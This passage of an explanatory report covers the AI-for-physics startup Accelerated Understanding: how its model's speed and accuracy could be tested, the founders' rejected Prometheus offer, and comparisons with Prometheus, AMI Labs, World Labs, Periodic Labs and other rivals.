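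The solver that produces the reference solutions must have an error well below the model's. The group can estimate that error by repeating a few runs on a finer grid with shorter time steps. To save storage, it can score the model on each moment as the solver produces it and then discard the data.

To compare speed, the model and the solver would run on the same type of accelerator, with the solver run at several resolutions to find the fastest run that matches the model's accuracy. Both times would include loading the input and saving the requested output. The report should give both the waiting time for a single query and the average time per query in a large batch, because a system that answers 1,000 queries together in ten seconds may still take ten seconds to answer one.

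A speed claim should also give the total accelerator time. Suppose the model answers in one minute on 4,500 accelerators, and an equally accurate solver takes ten hours on eight. The model is 600 times faster but uses 75 accelerator-hours to the solver's 80, so the customer gets the answer much sooner and saves little accelerator time.

The company and the testers would publish the tasks, scoring measures and pass marks before the first run, and all the results afterwards. For the chip task, the pass mark might be predicting the peak temperature to within two degrees in 99% of cases.

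## The founders, the Prometheus offer and rival companies

Anandkumar and Jenik had been running Accelerated Understanding for less than a year when the investor Vik Bajaj approached them about a venture with a similar idea and far more money. They turned it down, and Bajaj instead built the company, Prometheus, with Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. It is now the richest of several startups developing AI for the physical world.

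### From Amazon and Nvidia to their own company

Anandkumar studied at IIT Madras and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Cornell University, according to Business Standard. She then worked as a scientist at Amazon, where she attended small AI summits that Bezos hosted. Nvidia hired her in 2018. For five years, Dastin reports, she led a team looking for new ways to use the company's GPUs for advanced AI. She was also a Caltech professor during this time. The 2023 ACM ByteCast episode *Anima Anandkumar* lists her as Bren Professor of Computing at Caltech and Senior Director of AI Research at Nvidia.

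Neural operators date from those years. Anima Anandkumar's Caltech faculty profile credits her with inventing them. Dastin writes that she "helped pioneer" them, which fits the published record better because the 2020 papers had several authors.

The idea for the company grew out of a weather project at Nvidia. Her team showed that AI could produce forecasts as accurately as the forecasters' own computations, and faster. The results amazed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who presented her work on neural operators at Nvidia's annual GTC conference in 2021. The project was probably FourCastNet, in which case Huang showed it to Nvidia's customers before the paper came out in February 2022.

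Anandkumar told Dastin that Huang encouraged her to pursue the idea. When she remarked that AI could eat physics theorists' lunch, he replied, "I want it to eat all their lunches." Nvidia also had a commercial reason to be enthusiastic, because many numerical solvers still run on conventional processors, and an engineer who switches to a neural operator may need to buy or rent GPUs.

Much less is publicly known about Jenik, whose background in AI infrastructure is relevant to building a model that has to run across many processors. The couple started the company in early 2024, according to Business Standard, a few months after Anandkumar left Nvidia.

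### The dinner and the offer letter

Dastin bases his account of the Prometheus offer on meeting records and a copy of the offer letter, both of which Reuters saw. In late 2024, Bajaj discussed a collaboration with Anandkumar and Jenik over dinner in greater Los Angeles.

Bajaj is a physicist and chemist. According to The Decoder's *Jeff Bezos launches Project Prometheus, a $6.2 billion AI bet*, he had worked at Google X on the self-driving car that became Waymo, co-founded the life sciences company Verily, and led Foresite Labs, which incubates startups. Prometheus barely existed at the time of the dinner. It began inside Foresite Labs in 2024 under the name FL2024-008 INC, according to an article for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark by 宇航猿 (2026), in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*. (The title means roughly "Valued at $41 billion, Bezos builds the OpenAI of the physical world".)

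After the dinner, Bajaj discussed an offer letter titled "Project Prometheus" with the couple. Anandkumar could be the public face of the company, sit on its board and be responsible for its scientific vision. Jenik would be a board observer, who normally attends meetings but has no vote. Together they could get a 35% stake and a combined salary of $1 million a year, doubling after three months of work. The letter also outlined more than $2 billion in "committed rounds" of financing from investors including Bezos, through Series B, usually a startup's second large funding round.

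The stake and the salary were for the two founders together, and the $2 billion was capital for the company, not a payment to them. Several machine-written summaries misstate these terms.

Dastin writes that Bajaj's side pitched the pair on leading Prometheus, although the terms he reports do not include the title of chief executive. He doesn't report why they declined, what would have happened to Accelerated Understanding, or how long they would have had to stay to earn their shares. The pair kept building on their own, and Prometheus declined to comment.

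Investors valued Prometheus at $41 billion in June 2026, so the 35% stake they gave up would be worth about $14 billion on paper. But a founder's percentage shrinks as the company sells new shares. If the $41 billion includes the $12 billion that Prometheus had just raised, the earlier shareholders' part was worth $29 billion, and 35% of that is about $10 billion. The previous funding round would have reduced it further. It is also impossible to know what investors would have paid for a Prometheus led by someone other than Bezos.

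### What Prometheus became

Bezos was at first only an investor. He said in a CNBC interview, *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), that the work impressed him so much that he "couldn't sit on the sidelines". Fortune (2025), citing the New York Times, reported in November that he had become co-chief executive alongside Bajaj, his most significant operational role since he stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021.

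Prometheus raised $6.2 billion in its Series A, about three times what the offer letter had outlined for all rounds through Series B. The $12 billion Series B followed in June 2026. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) lists JPMorgan, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, DST Global and Arch Venture Partners among the investors, along with Bezos, the largest backer of the Series A.

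According to Dastin, Prometheus aims to build AI that can automate the manufacturing of complex physical systems. Its leaders put more emphasis on the steps before manufacturing. They want to build an "artificial general engineer", a set of tools for designing an object, predicting whether it will work and planning how to make it. Axios reports that the company doesn't aim to automate factories, though engineers could use its tools to design one. GeekWire (2026) quotes Bezos calling the product "a very, very modern version" of computer-aided design. He told Axios that a customer who wants an existing jet engine with 10% more thrust may have to wait ten years, and that Prometheus hopes to make such work at least ten times faster.

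Bezos made more specific claims at a Semafor conference in Menlo Park on November 17, 2026. He said the system could design an analogue chip, a radio device or a valve in 12 hours, 宇航猿 reports, while a team of 10 to 20 engineers would need six to nine months. That is between 5 and 15 years of work for one person. His rocket company, Blue Origin, is privately testing the tools on two projects. The GeekPark article doesn't say whether anyone has built and measured the 12-hour designs, and testing a valve that has to hold under high pressure may take longer than designing it.

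The same article describes a demonstration in which an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, gave the system a single prompt asking for a new design. The system compared a four-rotor craft, a fixed-wing aircraft and a helicopter with two rotors turning in opposite directions on one shaft. It chose the last, which is also Ingenuity's layout, and calculated the width of the blades for the thin Martian air. Ingenuity is famous and well documented, so the model could have picked up the answer from its training data. The result would be impressive if the model had derived it from the physics, but a machine that nobody has designed yet would be a better test.

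Prometheus had about 250 employees by November, up from 150 in June. It had leased about 9,300 square metres of industrial space in West Oakland, chosen for its heavy-duty power supply. The company has now raised about $14.5 billion, a figure the GeekPark article attributes to Bezos. The two announced rounds add up to $18.2 billion, so about $3.7 billion was probably counted twice or has yet to arrive. According to the article, the $12 billion round included some earlier funding arrangements. Prometheus has not given a release date for a product.

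### Prometheus and Accelerated Understanding compared

Accelerated Understanding and Prometheus start from much the same argument. Bajaj told CNBC that nobody builds a bridge or a jet engine through words alone, and that an AI has to understand "three-dimensional forces and fields and how they change over time." According to 宇航猿, Prometheus is also building surrogate models for simulation and one model that covers several kinds of physics. This overlap helps explain why Bajaj wanted Anandkumar, although Prometheus has not disclosed whether it uses neural operators.

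The companies differ in how much of the engineer's job they try to cover. At the November conference, Bezos said that Newton, Einstein, Maxwell and three other great physicists would probably have no idea where to start building a toaster oven. Knowing the equations of physics doesn't help much with practical design choices, such as which hinge to use.

That is a serious objection to a company that sells physics alone. Suppose an engineer wants to make a toaster oven smaller. Accelerated Understanding's model could in principle predict that the outer casing will reach 90 °C and that a wider air gap would lower the temperature. But it would not account for a factory press that cannot bend the steel for that gap, or a new hinge that costs twice as much. Prometheus wants its system to handle the physics, the manufacturing limits and the costs.

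But the engineer already knows about the press and the hinge. If waiting for simulations is what slows her down, a fast and accurate physics model is enough, and building one is a much smaller task. Bezos told CNBC that there are thousands of manufacturing processes, including hundreds of kinds of welding. These processes have less in common than heat in a chip and heat in a turbine, which obey the same equation. One of Prometheus's own early researchers, quoted anonymously by 宇航猿, doubts that a single general engineer can exist.

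Prometheus probably has the advantage in real-world data. Hoffman (2026), in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, reports that Prometheus's training data come from the laws of physics and test results supplied by manufacturers. Bajaj said the company creates most of the data itself, as Accelerated Understanding reportedly does with solvers. The manufacturers' results can reveal what simulations leave out, such as cracks in precision castings that a solver would never produce if it assumed a perfect mould. Workers still look for these cracks in X-ray images, add insulation to parts of the mould and try again.

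Such results are hard to get, because many factories have no digital monitoring and those with valuable data guard it. Bezos advises companies with unique data not to share it. One way around this is to own the factories. 宇航猿 cites reports from early 2026 that Bezos and Bajaj were planning a holding company with up to $100 billion to buy manufacturers. They declined to discuss it with Axios, but Bezos told CNBC that they might buy parts of companies that could benefit from the technology. By November he was talking about investing in some companies that use Prometheus's tools. Accelerated Understanding has announced nothing similar, so it will depend on customers for measurements.

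Critics have called Prometheus's plans vague. Hoffman describes its answer to what AI will do for the economy as "hazy" and notes the suspicion that investors are chasing Bezos's name. Accelerated Understanding has been similarly vague about its model's accuracy.

### World models and other rivals

Dastin also compares Accelerated Understanding with startups that build world models, AI systems meant to understand spatial reality better than a model trained on text can. He names two of the people behind them, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. (Bezos told CNBC that Prometheus is not building world models, contrary to rumour.)

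LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, leads Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. It raised a seed round of $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to SuanNi, in *Why Yann LeCun’s New Startup Is Betting on Physics‑Based AI*. Its models use a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder f turns what the model sees now, x, into a list of numbers that describes it, and does the same for what happens next, y. A second network g then tries to predict the second description from the first. In its simplest form, training minimises

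‖g(f(x)) − f(y)‖²

The model predicts an encoder's description of y rather than y itself. Shown a video of a kettle, it can predict that the water will boil without predicting the shape of every wisp of steam, which would be impossible. But if the encoder gave everything the same description, the prediction error would be zero and the encoder would learn nothing, so developers have to add a rule that prevents this.

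Leaving out detail makes sense for a self-driving car, which has to predict that a cyclist is about to turn but can ignore the leaves on the trees. It is riskier in chip design, where an encoder could easily discard a tiny hot spot along with the unimportant detail. Accelerated Understanding's model predicts a value at every point, which suits chip design better but takes far more computation. SuanNi lists healthcare, autonomous driving and manufacturing as AMI's target fields, so the two companies might still compete for some factory customers.

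Li's company, World Labs, is further from engineering. Its Marble model, released in 2025, generates three-dimensional scenes from text, pictures or video for uses such as games, films and robot training. Marble has to make a bridge look right from every angle, but it does not have to calculate how much weight the bridge could carry.

Periodic Labs, a startup co-founded by former OpenAI research executive Liam Fedus, combines AI with robotic laboratories that make and test new materials. Bezos contributed to its $300 million seed round. Periodic wants to run experiments faster, whereas Anandkumar wants simulation to replace most of them. Each Periodic test takes longer than running a surrogate model but produces real measurements, which matter most where nobody trusts the equations.

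Physical Superintelligence relies on AI reasoning. Semafor's *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency* (2026) reports that the company launched in September with $58 million and a team of AI "physicists", collectively called Emmy, to work on unsolved physics problems. Anandkumar's haystack objection applies to Emmy, since someone still has to test what it proposes. A company like this could also become a customer for a fast physics model.

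The most direct competitors may be firms that already sell AI for engineering simulation. 宇航猿 names P-1 AI, which is developing an AI agent for engineering tasks, and Neural Concept, a Swiss company that trains surrogate models on a customer's existing simulations to predict how a new part will perform. A car maker with thousands of old crash or airflow simulations can get a specialised surrogate this way, without waiting for one model that covers all of physics. To compete, Accelerated Understanding's model would have to be more accurate or need far fewer examples.

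| Company | What its AI produces | Main source of data | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Understanding | Physical quantities at every point in space and time | Solvers and the governing equations | Chip, energy and aerospace companies, among others |
| Prometheus | Designs, with predictions of how they will perform | Its own simulations and manufacturers' test results | Engineers who design and make physical products |
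| AMI Labs | Predictions of what happens next, in abstract form | Probably video and other sensor data | Healthcare, driving and manufacturing companies |
| World Labs | Three-dimensional scenes | Probably images and video | Makers of games, films and robot simulations |
| Periodic Labs | New materials | Experiments in robotic laboratories | Industries that need better materials |
| Neural Concept | Predictions for a particular kind of part | The customer's own simulations | Car makers and other engineering firms |

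### Accelerated Understanding's funding and partners

Nobody outside the company and its backers seems to know how much money Accelerated Understanding has. Anandkumar would not discuss funding with Dastin or name the computing providers that supply the company's hardware.

Nvidia is an obvious guess for the supplier of the machines, given her years there and Huang's encouragement, but a cloud provider could equally have supplied them. Nvidia did not reply when Reuters asked whether it was backing the company. It would be an awkward partner in one respect, because its software helps chip makers build their own surrogates.

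The partnerships matter because the hardware is expensive. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, the 4,500 accelerators in the earlier estimate for the five-trillion-point test would cost $13,500 an hour, or about $118 million a year. A company could afford a test lasting a few hours without a large investor, but probably not months of training at anything like that scale. Prometheus has a much larger budget, and Bezos told CNBC that computing takes up a big chunk of it. Accelerated Understanding has not disclosed what its partners get in return for the hardware, or how long they have agreed to provide it.

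The last substantial news of the company came from an interview in Business Standard on October 28, 2026, in which Anandkumar mentioned its work with chip makers. TIME had already named her one of the year's 100 most influential people in AI. As of early December, the company does not appear to have announced a funding round, named a customer or published a technical report on its model.
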